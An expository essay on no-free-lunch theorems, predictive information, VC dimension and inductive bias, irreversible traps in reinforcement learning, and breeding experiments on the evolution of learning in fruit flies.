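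The theorem ignores running time. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) emphasises that it also does not cover methods that revisit points, as many methods in practical use do. A method that keeps re-evaluating the same point does worse than one that moves on to new points, whatever the environment.

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that the same equality holds for many smaller sets of functions, and found exactly which ones. A set is *closed under permutation* if shuffling the values of any function in it among the inputs always gives a function in the set. As Igel and Toussaint state the result in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (2004), when the functions in a set are equally likely, all search methods have the same average performance on every measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

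For example, suppose exactly one of the eight bowls is tasty. There are eight such functions, one for each place the tasty bowl could be. Shuffling only moves the tasty bowl somewhere else, so the set is closed. Finding the tasty bowl takes 4.5 tries on average, whatever order we try the bowls in. Now suppose we learn that the tasty bowl isn't the one in the corner. Seven functions remain, and the set is no longer closed, because a shuffle could put the tasty bowl back in the corner. Finding it now takes 4 tries on average if we leave the corner bowl until last, and 5 if we start with it.

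*Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains why closure has this effect. Even if a searcher knows how many of the untried points have each value, every arrangement of those values over those points is still equally likely. For example, the searcher may know that three good points are left but have no information about where they are.

Methods that all perform equally can still all perform well. If *n* of *N* inputs are good and could be anywhere, Igel and Toussaint give the average number of tries needed to find one as (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1). With a million inputs of which 10,000 are good, any method takes about 100 tries on average. Thomas English similarly observed that in highly random functions, a correct guess about a value is essentially an accident, but random sampling finds good values efficiently because they are as common and as evenly spread as bad ones.

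### How rare are closed sets?

Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted the sets of functions that are closed under permutation. Shuffling a function's values among its inputs doesn't change its tally, the number of inputs that have each value, and any two functions with the same tally can be shuffled into each other. So if a closed set contains one function with a given tally, it contains all of them, and each closed set corresponds to a choice of which tallies to include.

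With eight bowls and two outcomes, there are nine tallies, from no tasty bowls to eight. They contain 1, 8, 28, 56, 70, 56, 28, 8 and 1 functions, which add up to 256. A closed set includes or leaves out all the functions in each tally, so there are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 non-empty closed sets, out of 2²⁵⁶ − 1 non-empty sets of functions. In general, *n* inputs and *k* outputs allow *H* = (*n* + *k* − 1)!/(*n*!(*k* − 1)!) tallies and 2ᴴ − 1 non-empty closed sets.

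| Inputs (two outputs) | Non-empty sets of functions | Closed under permutation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| 3 | 255 | 15 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 65,535 | 31 | 0.05% |
| 8 | about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 511 | about 4.4 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |

(For eight inputs, Igel and Toussaint's article says that the share is far below 10⁻¹⁷⁰, which does not follow from their own formula.)

According to *Beyond No Free Lunch*, results like this led many researchers to conclude that the theorems matter little in practice. The count does show that adding or removing a single function usually breaks the exact condition. But the share treats every set of functions as equally likely, which is the same kind of uniform average that critics objected to. Real problems don't come from drawing a set of functions at random, so if nearly all of them came from the 511 closed sets, it wouldn't matter that the other sets were more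 numerous.

Igel and Toussaint noticed this gap and offered a better argument. In most real problems, some inputs are neighbours and others are not, and this constrains their values. On a map of heights, for instance, the highest point is not next to the lowest. A shuffle can put any two values side by side, so a set of maps that all obey this rule is not closed (unless all of them are flat). A set defined by a limit on the number of local minima (points lower than all their neighbours) is also not closed if the limit excludes some rearrangement of a function in the set. Streeter (2003) showed that the theorem also fails for sets of functions whose descriptions are short enough. Because these arguments rest on facts about the problems, they are much stronger evidence than the count that real search problems fall outside the theorem.

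When a set of environments isn't closed, the theorem doesn't apply and at least two methods differ on some measure of performance, but the difference may be tiny. For example, the set of 256 oatmeal environments is no longer closed if we remove the one in which only the corner bowl is tasty. The corner bowl is then tasty in 127 of the remaining 255 environments and every other bowl in 128, so a searcher who knows this can start with a 50.2% chance of success instead of 49.8%. Igel and Toussaint call this kind of advantage a "free appetizer".

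Sets drawn at random are no better. Suppose there are a hundred inputs and two possible outputs, and a coin toss decides whether each function is in the set. The set is almost certainly not closed, but the chance that any particular input has a good value is still 50% to about fifteen decimal places. The chance stays close to 50% until the searcher has tried nearly every input, even if the searcher knows every function in the set. So for most of a search, the vast majority of sets that are exceptions to the theorem give a clever searcher almost no advantage. Clever searching works on real problems because their functions have properties in common, such as smoothness, and the rarity of closed sets is no evidence of such properties.

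### Why prediction can succeed where search can't

Closure under permutation makes search methods perform equally well, but it does not do the same for learners. The set that contains only "every bowl is tasty" and "no bowl is tasty" is closed, since shuffling identical values changes nothing. Before the first taste, each environment has a probability of one half. After it, a learner that predicts the same outcome for the seven remaining bowls is right about all of them, and one that predicts the opposite is wrong about all of them. The first taste doesn't help someone search for a tasty bowl, though, because if that bowl was bad, so are the others, and if it was good, any other choice would have been just as good.

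Prediction requires knowing the value of an unseen input, while search requires knowing which unseen inputs are better than others. For example, suppose somebody has tried three of the four hot bowls and found all three tasty. The table gives the chance that each remaining bowl is tasty under various assumptions.

| Possible environments | The last hot bowl | Each cold bowl |
|---|---|---|
| All 256, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 |
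| All tasty or none tasty, equally likely | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly four tasty, all 70 equally likely | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| All 256, with each number of tasty bowls equally likely | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Only temperature matters, all four equally likely | 1 | 1/2 |

Experience helps with prediction in every row except the top one, because at least one chance in each has moved away from 1/2. It helps with search only in the bottom row, where the two columns differ and the searcher should choose the hot bowl. The set in that row isn't closed under shuffling, since a shuffle could swap a hot bowl's value with a cold bowl's.

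In the fourth row, the weights are far from equal. The environment in which all eight bowls are tasty has probability 1/9, while each environment with exactly four tasty bowls has probability 1/630. All search methods still do equally well on average. Igel and Toussaint proved that this happens exactly when the prior gives the same probability to any two environments with the same tally, however much the probabilities differ between tallies. For search, then, the result requires all rearrangements of an environment to be equally likely, but not all environments.

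To prove the converse, they suppose that two functions have the same tally but different probabilities. One searcher goes through the inputs in a fixed order and another in a shuffled order, chosen so that the first gets the same list of values on one function as the second gets on the other. A measure that awards a point only for that exact list then gives the two searchers different averages. This measure is very artificial, which is another reason not to read much into a failure of the condition alone.

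### Independence

Marc Toussaint later restated the theorem in terms of probability in *No Free Lunch* (2024), a set of lecture notes from the Technical University of Berlin. Toussaint assumes that the values at different inputs are independent and all have the same distribution. Let *h*(*y*) be the probability that an input has value *y*. Then whatever a search method has already seen, and whichever untried input it picks, the probability that it sees *y* next is *h*(*y*). The sequence of values a method sees therefore has the same distribution for every method. Toussaint also proves the converse: if every method sees a sequence of independent draws from *h*, the values at different inputs must be independent and all have distribution *h*. The *mutual information* between any two of them is then zero, so learning one doesn't help predict the other.

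Under this condition, experience is useless for prediction as well as for search, and the weights still don't have to be equal. Suppose each of the eight bowls independently has a 90% chance of being tasty. The environment in which all are tasty then has a probability of 43%, and the one in which none are has a probability of one in a hundred million. Learners no longer do equally well, since "always tasty" is wrong 10% of the time and "never tasty" is wrong 90% of the time. Even so, someone who knows the 90% figure can't improve on "always tasty" by studying past bowls. Independence is therefore enough to make the past useless as a guide, but all learners do equally well only if the two outcomes are also equally likely.

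Independence is a stricter condition than closure under permutation, though Toussaint's notes treat the two as equivalent. In the example where every bowl is tasty or none is, the set is closed under permutation, and every search method finds the same run of identical values. But the values are not independent, because any bowl's value reveals all the others. Igel and Toussaint are more careful in their 2004 paper, where they say that independence with a common distribution is sufficient but not necessary for search methods to perform equally.

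All of this assumes a finite number of inputs, as on any digital computer. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no such theorems hold except in a few extreme cases. One of these is a function that has the same value everywhere, like the oatmeal that is either always tasty or never tasty. If a function is continuous, its value at one point is a good guide to its values very close by. Toussaint leaves the technical question to mathematicians, but thinks the main point still holds if we forbid a method to revisit points or their near neighbours. If values at points further apart are independent, no method can use one to predict another.

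## What must past and future share for experience to help?

When outcomes are independent and we already know their chances, no record of past cases can improve the next prediction. Experience helps only if it is evidence about unseen cases. We can measure how much evidence it provides, which depends on the environment and on what we already know about it, not on how clever the learner is.

### Predictive information

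Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, defined the *predictive information* in a series of observations as the mutual information between its past and its future. To calculate it, take the probability of a future given the past, divide by the probability that the same future would have if we knew nothing of the past, and average the logarithm of this ratio over everything that might happen:

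predictive information = average of log₂ [*P*(future given past) / *P*(future)]

The result is in bits, where one bit is the information gained from seeing how a fair coin landed. For a series of fair tosses, the ratio is always 0.5/0.5 = 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the predictive information is zero however long the record is.

Now imagine a town where every day is either sunny or rainy, both equally often, and each day has a 90% chance of matching the day before. Without a record, the chance of sun tomorrow is 0.5. Someone who knows today's weather gives 0.9 to the same weather tomorrow and 0.1 to a change. Nine times out of ten the ratio turns out to be 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and one time in ten it is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the average is

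0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits.

Only the latest day matters here, so a thousand-day record contains the same 0.531 bits about the future as a one-day record.

In a second town, the weather *changes* on 90% of days. The predictive information is again 0.531 bits, but the forecast "same as today", which is right 90% of the time in the first town, is right only 10% of the time here. So experience can help even when the future doesn't resemble the past, as long as the future depends on the past and the learner uses that dependence correctly. A newcomer who thinks they are equally likely to be in either town learns nothing about tomorrow from today's weather alone. After two days of the same weather, the newcomer should put the chance of a third such day at 82%.

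Predictive information can also be zero because there is nothing left to find out. The street lamp's record repeats "100" forever. Someone who doesn't know where in the cycle the record begins can gain log₂ 3 bits (about 1.6), all of it from the first two entries. Someone who knows the starting point can already predict every entry correctly, so they gain nothing from the record.

In search, information limits what any method can achieve. Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, proved that a method's average chance of hitting a target with one query is at most

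(*I* + *D* + 1) / *B*

where *I* is the mutual information between the data and the targets' locations, *D* measures how far those locations are from being equally likely to begin with, and *B* is the difficulty of the search in bits (20 if one item in 2²⁰, about a million, is a target). Suppose *D* is zero and the data carry 4 bits. The limit is then 5/20, or 25%. Data that name the target outright one time in five, and are blank otherwise, carry 4 bits on average and allow a success rate of about 20%. But data that always narrow the search to a sixteenth of the items also carry 4 bits, and with those the chance is only 1 in 65,536. A given amount of information can be worth a lot or very little, depending on what it is about.

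### Ruling out some of the functions

The simplest way for seen cases to carry information about unseen ones is for some functions to be impossible. If only temperature affects the taste of oatmeal, just four of the 256 functions on the eight bowls remain possible, and tasting one hot bowl and one cold bowl shows how the other six taste.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook theorem covers the case where no possibility is ruled out in advance. For any learner that answers yes-or-no questions and sees fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs, there is an environment in which some function makes no errors, yet the learner has at least a 1/7 probability of having an error of at least 1/8. Error here is the chance of a wrong answer on a freshly drawn case, which may be one the learner has already seen. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalised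 the result for the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of computer-checked mathematics.

The two odd-looking fractions come from a short argument:

1. Suppose the learner gets *m* examples. Choose any 2*m* inputs, and let every case be one of them, with equal chances. The learner sees at most half of them.
2. Average over all ways of assigning answers to these inputs. On the unseen half or more, the learner is wrong half the time, so its average error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
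3. At least one assignment must be as bad for the learner as the average. In that environment its expected error is at least 1/4.
4. If the error reached 1/8 with a probability below 1/7, the expected error would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4, even if the learner were wrong about everything on those bad occasions. That contradicts step 3.

The worst-case error rises when the learner sees fewer examples. If it sees at most a tenth of the inputs, the same reasoning shows that its expected error is at least 45% in some environment.

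The argument requires only that every pattern of answers be possible on some set of 2*m* inputs, not that every function be possible. This suggests a way to measure how restricted a class of functions is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its functions can produce every pattern of answers on that set. The *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

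Suppose the class contains the rules of the form "oatmeal is tasty if it is cooler than a certain temperature". Such a rule can make a single bowl tasty or not, but none makes the hotter of two bowls tasty and the cooler one not, so the VC dimension is 1. For rules of the form "tasty between two temperatures", it is 2, since no such rule makes the hottest and coldest of three bowls tasty but not the middle one. If temperature and sweetness must each lie within a range, it is 4. In these examples, the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable numbers in a rule, but that isn't always so. A wave with only its frequency adjustable has infinite VC dimension, because we can choose a set of inputs of any size for which every pattern of answers is matched by some frequency.

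If a class has VC dimension *d*, the theorem applies to any learner with *d*/2 examples or fewer, even if we know that the true function is in the class. If *d* is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every environment in the class. If *d* is finite, some number always is. To have an error of at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, a learner needs at most a constant times

[*d* × ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ε

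examples when some function in the class is perfect. When none is, and the learner only has to come within ε of the best one, it needs about [*d* + ln(1/δ)] / ε² examples, again times a constant. The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in either formula. For the rule about cool oatmeal, 74 tastings are enough for 95% confidence in an error of at most 5%, whether the thermometer distinguishes a hundred temperatures or a billion.

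This guarantee already assumes a link between past and future, namely that the examples and the later cases are independent draws from the same distribution. How long this assumption must hold is a separate problem.

### A small class can be the wrong one

A finite VC dimension ensures that the learner gets close to the best function in its class, but even the best one may be bad. Ebtekar and colleagues show how bad with an example on the numbers 0 to 18. They compare two families of 361 rules, the straight lines, which include *f*(*x*) = *x*, and the family *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b*, which includes the odd-looking cubic. Each family has a rule that fits the three observations perfectly. Because both families are small, a good fit on many random examples would be about equally reassuring for either.

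Suppose the truth is *f*(*x*) = *x*, but a learner has chosen the cubic family. Subtracting *x* from any rule in that family leaves a cubic, which has at most three zeros, even in this wrap-round arithmetic. So every rule in the family is wrong on at least sixteen of the nineteen inputs, an error of at least 84%. The same holds for the straight lines if the truth is the odd-looking cubic, even though each family is perfect in the environment that matches it.

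Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the wrong small family will usually fit even the training data badly, which warns the learner of the mistake. With three inputs chosen at random, the wrong family here can match all three answers only one time in nineteen, and with four inputs it never can. The example depends on using one of the unlucky trios, 4, 8 and 11. But a bad fit shows only that the family is wrong, not which of the countless other small families to try next.

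The learner could instead start with all 130,321 cubics, a class that contains both families. The three observations then leave nineteen rules, one for each possible value at 0, and a fourth observation leaves only one. The wider class contains the true rule in more environments but needs more data, and it is still a tiny part of the roughly 2 × 10²⁴ functions on these inputs. If the true rule is "round down to the nearest ten", for example, the best cubic always gives 0 and is wrong on nine of the nineteen inputs.

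A learner overfits when it does much worse on new cases than on its training data, and underfits when it does badly even on the training data. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, we can provably prevent either problem, but apparently not both. Limiting the learner to a small class of functions protects against overfitting, while using a class that contains every function protects against underfitting. Avoiding both depends on some fact about the environment.

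### Smoothness and symmetry

One such fact is that similar cases often have similar outcomes. Suppose the temperature along a 100-kilometre road changes by at most one degree per kilometre. If a reading at one point is 15 degrees, the temperature three kilometres away must be between 12 and 18 degrees, but the reading hardly constrains the temperature fifty kilometres away. To know the temperature everywhere to within two degrees, we need a reading every four kilometres, or 25 in all.

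This kind of regularity also helps search, because it makes some untried points more promising than others. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* proves that, under certain conditions, a method that looks near good points beats one that picks points blindly if neighbouring points are similar.

Smoothness becomes less helpful as the number of relevant features grows. At the same spacing, a square region takes 25² = 625 readings, and a problem with ten numerical features takes 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion. In high dimensions, nearly every new case is far from every old one, so a learner needs some further regularity to learn from a realistic amount of data.

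Symmetry can link cases that are far apart. If an outcome stays the same, or changes in a known way, when we transform the input, then one observation covers every input that the transformation can reach. On the numbers 0 to 18, suppose we know that reversing the sign of the input always reverses the sign of the output. Since −8 is the same as 11 in this arithmetic, observing that 8 goes to 8 implies that 11 goes to 11. The observation at 4 fixes the value at 15, and the value at 0 must be 0, because no other number there is its own negative. The values at the other inputs remain undetermined, and these inferences hold only if the function has the symmetry. The cubic sends 0 to 9, so it doesn't have this symmetry.

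In image recognition, for example, a cat is still a cat if it moves to another corner of the picture. Convolutional neural networks have this built in, because they apply the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image. Ebtekar and colleagues quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that networks with little more than this built in greatly outperformed earlier systems with hand-designed features. They add that methods with even weaker built-in structure have since largely replaced convolutional networks. Designers evidently don't have to build every useful symmetry into a learner, as long as the images have it and the learner's remaining biases let it find the symmetry in the data.

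### Stable frequencies

Sometimes the order of outcomes has no pattern, and the only regularity is how common each outcome is. A series is *exchangeable* if every rearrangement of it is equally probable. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an endless exchangeable series of yes-or-no outcomes behaves as if somebody had picked a bent coin at random and then tossed it forever. Past tosses help because they are evidence of how bent the coin is. If all chances of heads between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first, then after *s* heads in *n* tosses, the chance of another head is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a rule that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. After three tasty bowls out of three, the rule gives 4/5, the same figure as when every number of tasty bowls was equally likely.

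Exchangeability doesn't guarantee that the past will help, since tosses of a coin known to be fair are exchangeable too. It doesn't help with search either, because all search methods do equally well exactly when all rearrangements are equally probable.

Bialek and colleagues worked out how quickly such learning proceeds. When a rule has *K* unknown numbers in it, the predictive information in *N* observations grows like (*K*/2) × log₂ *N*. For a coin with an unknown bend, *K* is 1, so every doubling of the record adds about half a bit. A thousand tosses contain about 726 bits on average if all bends are equally likely at first, and only about 4.4 of them have any bearing on later tosses. This is still enough to know the chance of heads to within about three percentage points. The other 720 or so bits record which particular tosses came up heads, and no one will ever need them again. Bialek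 and colleagues describe this as a law of diminishing returns. (A senior colleague told them it was an argument for changing fields before becoming too expert.)

The returns diminish more slowly when the unknown is an entire smooth curve instead of a few numbers. Predictive information then grows as a power of the length of the record, because more data keep revealing finer detail in the curve. In the first town, where we already know how persistent the weather is, predictive information never rises above 0.531 bits.

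### Compressibility

Each of these regularities makes descriptions shorter. A full table of a function on the numbers 0 to 18 takes about 81 bits, but picking one of the 361 straight lines takes 8.5. In the town with persistent weather, a good code can record a thousand days in about 470 bits instead of 1,000, because each day's weather is usually predictable from the day before.

Experience helps only if the past and future together have a shorter description than the two described separately. If a thousand fair coin tosses are recorded and then replayed, neither the tosses nor the replay can be compressed alone, but the first determines the second, so the whole sequence takes only half the space of the two described separately. Conversely, if the street lamp's record were followed by the binary digits of π, a short program could print either part, but the first part wouldn't help predict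 the second.

The saving, where there is one, is the mutual algorithmic information in Schmidhuber's argument. Predictive information is an average over everything that might have happened, so it requires probabilities. The algorithmic version applies to a single record and requires only a universal computer. It is the broadest of the regularities here, and for that reason also the vaguest. Ebtekar and colleagues note that for *any* prior there is a code in which the environments it favours have the shortest descriptions, so "the world is compressible" doesn't mean much until somebody fixes the language. (Whether real data are compressible in the languages we actually use is an empirical matter.)

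### When a mistake is permanent

A wrong prediction about today's oatmeal doesn't change tomorrow's oatmeal, but a learner that acts can change what it will face later. Even perfect information may then come too late to help.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a theoretical treatment of ideal learning agents, gives a simple example. A learner must go through one of two doors and can never come back. One door leads to a reward of 1 in every round from then on, and the other to a reward of 0. The good door is the left one in one possible environment and the right one in the other. The table shows the total reward over 1,000 rounds. Its last row is for a version in which the learner may change doors after each round.

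| Learner | Left door is good | Right door is good |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left | 1,000 | 0 |
| Goes right | 0 | 1,000 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 500 on average | 500 on average |
| May change doors: starts left, switches if it gets 0 | 1,000 | 999 |

A learner's *regret* is how much worse it does than a chosen rival, here one who knows which door is good. If the learner goes left with probability *p*, its expected rewards in the two environments are 1,000*p* and 1,000(1 − *p*). These add up to 1,000, so its regret is at least 500 in one of the environments. Over a million rounds, that minimum rises to 500,000. If the doors stay open, the regret is never more than 1, however many rounds there are.

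In both versions, the learner can tell with certainty from the first reward which environment it is in. Experience is worth 999 points in one version and nothing in the other because only one version leaves the learner a choice to make after that reward. A learner that acts therefore needs both predictive information and an environment that lets it recover from the mistakes it makes while learning.

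In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state a *trap* if entering it makes the learner's regret grow in proportion to the time horizon. Kosoy argues that no algorithm is guaranteed to avoid traps in every environment, because for any environment where one action is fatal and another is safe, there is a second environment where those roles are swapped.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* objects that it is unfair to penalize a learner a thousand points for one uninformed choice, and suggests counting wrong decisions instead of lost rewards. The wrong door then counts as one mistake, and a learner does well if its mistakes become rare. This is a reasonable way to judge the learner's reasoning, but it doesn't improve the outcome. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) observes that such standards treat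 a learner that has walked into hell as a success, since every action there is as good as any other. These standards also affect how designers build learners. Algorithms with good guarantees often work by trying everything, and Kosoy notes that they eventually enter every trap they come across. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) likewise calls it well known that agents designed for environments where every state stays reachable fall into traps if there are any.

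An agent can also lose out by never trying anything new. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes an agent with a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and a second action that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, if that time ever comes. Early on, the second action is worth testing. But if the agent tests it at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes about 99% sure that the second action will never give a reward, and from then on another test isn't worth losing the safe 1/2. If the second action starts to give 1 at step 150, the agent will never find out.

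Being able to recover from mistakes isn't always enough either. In another example from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, only one of a very large number of actions is right, and each wrong one earns 0 and does no damage. Each failure rules out only one action, so with a million actions a learner may fail 999,999 times before it succeeds. A learner with time for only a thousand attempts will probably never succeed.

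Plaut and colleagues sort the ways around traps into three kinds. We can assume that every error is recoverable, for instance because somebody occasionally resets the environment. We can give the learner enough prior knowledge to avoid the traps. Or we can let it ask for help. Kosoy analysed asking for help with a finite number of states and possible environments, and an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. If the time horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, Kosoy's bound on total regret grows about 1,000-fold, while the bound on requests for help grows only about tenfold. The learner therefore has to choose most of its actions itself, and it can end up performing better than an advisor who is safe but seldom picks the best action.

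Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to environments with infinitely many states, where a learner may never meet the same situation twice. Their learner asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. Over time, both its average regret compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help approach zero. To link past and future, the proof requires that similar situations call for similar actions and that somebody already knows which actions are fatal. The first requirement brings back the problem with smoothness in high dimensions. To halve the guaranteed average regret, the learner must run about 16 times as long if one number describes a situation, and about four million times as long if it takes ten.

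## How long must a regularity last for learning to pay?

Learning may not be worthwhile even if the past carries information about the future and no mistake is permanent. Suppose an insect lives for thirty days and each day visits one of two plants, only one of which has nectar. If the nectar moves at random every night, the insect has nothing to learn. If the nectar has been in plant A for as long as the species has existed, an insect born with a preference for plant A gets the full benefit without learning anything.

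### Change between lifetimes

The biologist David Stephens proposed a model of this trade-off in 1991. According to *On the Evolution of Learning*, he concluded that learning is advantageous for dealing with events that change between generations but are regular within one.

We can check this with the two plants. A learning insect visits a random plant on its first day. After that, it goes to whichever plant had nectar the day before. It always knows which one that was, because if the plant it visited was empty, the nectar was in the other. Suppose the ability to learn lowers its success rate by 5 percentage points. Its rival can't learn and always visits plant A. The table shows how often each insect succeeds over thirty days, after subtracting the learner's 5 points.

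| Where the nectar is | Learner | Always visits plant A |
|---|---|---|
| Always in plant A | 93% | 100% |
| In one plant for a whole generation, with a coin toss deciding which | 93% | 50% |
| In either plant, with a new coin toss every day | 45% | 50% |
| In plant A on 80% of days, at random | 62% | 80% |

The learner has an advantage only in the second row, where the nectar stays in one place for a lifetime and may then move. Change alone doesn't favour learning, since the nectar moves far more often in the third row and the learner has no advantage there. In the fourth row, a learner that tallied all its visits would do better than 62%, but it couldn't beat 80%, because the days are independent.

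### Reliability, cost and the best fixed action

These cases follow a simple rule. Let *r* be the reliability of experience, meaning the probability that what a learner has experienced indicates the action that is now best. Let *f* be the success rate of the best fixed action, and let *c* be the cost of learning, measured in the same units. A learner that acts on its experience does as well as *r* − *c*, so learning pays when

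*r* − *c* > *f*.

If experience is 90% reliable and learning subtracts 5 points, the learner scores 85%. That is 35 points more than a fixed action that succeeds half the time and 5 points more than one that succeeds 80% of the time, but 5 points less than one that succeeds 90% of the time.

It might seem that a clever animal could do better by combining an inborn preference with experience. With a single experience, it can't. Suppose plant A is best in 80% of generations, but an insect's experience indicates plant B. If experience is 90% reliable, the chance that B really is best is

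0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%,

so the insect should go to B. If experience is only 70% reliable, the same calculation gives 37%, and the insect should ignore what happened and go to A. In general, it should act on the experience only when *r* is greater than *f*, which is the rule again with a cost of zero.

Several experiences together are more reliable than one, but they take time to collect, and this is where the duration of the regularity matters. Suppose a learner spends its first *k* days trying things out, with a 50% success rate, and then succeeds with probability *r* until the regularity ends on day *n*. Its average success is *r* − *k*(*r* − ½)/*n* − *c*, which exceeds *f* when

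*n* > *k*(*r* − ½) / (*r* − *c* − *f*).

With four trial days, 90% reliability and a penalty of 5 points for learning, the regularity must last at least 5 days if the best fixed action succeeds half the time, and at least 33 days if it succeeds 80% of the time. If the fixed action succeeds at least 85% of the time, no duration is long enough. So a regularity worth learning for one animal may be too brief for another whose best fixed action succeeds more often.

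*A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (2024) reports a simulation in which time spent learning reduces the time left for foraging, and the length of the learning period can evolve. Learning persisted in a broad range of environments because better choices later made up for the lost time. But a random network can't yet make use of experience, so the learning period may at first shrink towards zero. The modellers therefore fixed it at 20 learning episodes for the first 10,000 generations, then let it evolve for another 50,000.

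Copying others can save the days spent on trials, but the information is older by the time an animal uses it. According to *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning*, models suggest that learning from others needs an intermediate rate of change. If the environment changes slowly enough, genetic adaptation keeps up and copying isn't needed, but if it changes too fast, the copied information is already out of date.

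### Breeding flies that learn

Experimenters can control how useful experience is to a population of fruit flies, because they choose which eggs become the next generation. In *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, Tadeusz Kawecki describes an experiment that he and Frederic Mery published in 2002. In each generation, the flies could lay eggs on two jellies, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one jelly contained quinine, which flies find bitter but can't smell. Mery and Kawecki then put out fresh jellies without quinine and bred only from the eggs laid on the flavour that had been quinine-free earlier. For the next generation, they put the quinine in the other flavour.

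This matches the second row of the table. The good flavour stayed the same throughout a fly's test but switched between generations, so an inborn liking for orange led flies to the good flavour only half the time. The original flies showed no detectable learning on this test. Within about two dozen generations, flies from all the selected populations learned to avoid the flavour that had been bitter, while flies from unselected populations still did not. The selected flies learned faster and remembered for longer. They still had a detectable preference after three hours, whereas unselected flies that had received more training lost most of theirs within one hour. The selected flies were also better at avoiding a smell that had been paired with violent shaking, though they had not been bred for this task.

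Mery and Kawecki showed that learning can evolve under conditions that should favour it, but testing the rule also requires conditions that shouldn't. Dunlap-Lehtilä did this in a 2009 dissertation supervised by Stephens, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, which varied both sides of the rule in fruit flies over 30 generations. The two variables were the reliability of experience and the "fixity" of the best action, meaning how consistently the same action was best. Whether learning or non-learning evolved depended on the combination of the two. Dunlap (the name on the later papers) and Stephens published the experiment in 2009, presenting it as the first experimental demonstration that some kinds of environmental change favour learning while others select against it.

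The rule should also hold separately for each kind of cue. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling found that rats learned to avoid a sweet drink if it was followed by sickness, but not if it was followed by an electric shock to the feet. Psychologists call this *prepared learning*, because animals learn some connections much more easily than others. A natural explanation is that, over the history of the species, taste predicted sickness reliably but other kinds of harm poorly.

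Dunlap and Stephens tested this explanation too, in an experiment published in 2014. Flies could learn to avoid quinine by its association with a smell or with a colour, and the experimenters varied the reliability of each cue in every combination. After 40 generations, flies from populations where smells had been reliable and colours had not were better at learning about smells than about colours. Where colours had been the reliable cue, the reverse was true. So selection changed what the flies learned easily, in the direction predicted by the reliability of the cues. Dunlap and Stephens (2016) point out in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning* that frequency matters as well as reliability. Even a perfectly reliable cue is of little use if an animal meets it only once in a hundred lifetimes.

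This evidence is good, but there isn't much of it. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, note that theoretical models differ in what they mean by "change", and that comparing living species requires assumptions about an evolutionary past that often can't be known. Breeding experiments avoid the second problem, but they are slow and depend on keeping the fly populations alive. Dunlap's laboratory reports on its website, Cognition on the Wing, that the evolved populations were lost when the pandemic shut the laboratory down.

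Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, also bred flies in a constant environment, where the same flavour was right in every generation. Learning improved there too, although the rule seems to predict that an inborn preference would be enough. The likely reason is that *f* has to be the success rate of a fixed response the flies actually have. At the start, the flies' innate preference was about 57% for orange and 40% for pineapple, so no fly had the perfect fixed response yet. The biologist Daniel Papaj had predicted in 1994 that learning would be favoured as long as the innate response fell short of the best one. By the same reasoning, the advantage should fade as the innate preference improves.

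Learning itself affects how fast an inborn preference evolves. The chance to learn slowed the evolution of a preference for orange when orange was always right, but sped up the evolution of a preference for pineapple when pineapple was always right. Kawecki suggests that this is because learning changes behaviour most in flies with no strong preference. If a population already leans towards the right fruit, learning helps these flies catch up with the rest, which weakens selection on inborn preferences. But if the population leans towards the wrong fruit, learning increases the advantage of the least biased flies, which strengthens selection.

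### What learning costs a fly

Mery distinguishes the disadvantages of being inexperienced, of having the ability to learn, and of using it. The formula above counts the first as trial days. A bumblebee, for example, needs practice before it can handle a new kind of flower efficiently, and some young birds die because they are not yet good at finding food.

To measure how much merely having the ability to learn better harms flies, Mery and Kawecki put fly eggs in tubes with eggs from a white-eyed strain and too little food for all of them, so that fewer than half survived to adulthood. Flies from the unselected populations made up about 80% of the survivors in their tubes, while flies from the populations that had evolved better learning made up about 55% in theirs. Crosses between the populations ruled out inbreeding as the explanation. In a later study, the better learners' lives were also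 shorter, by 15% for females and 10% for males.

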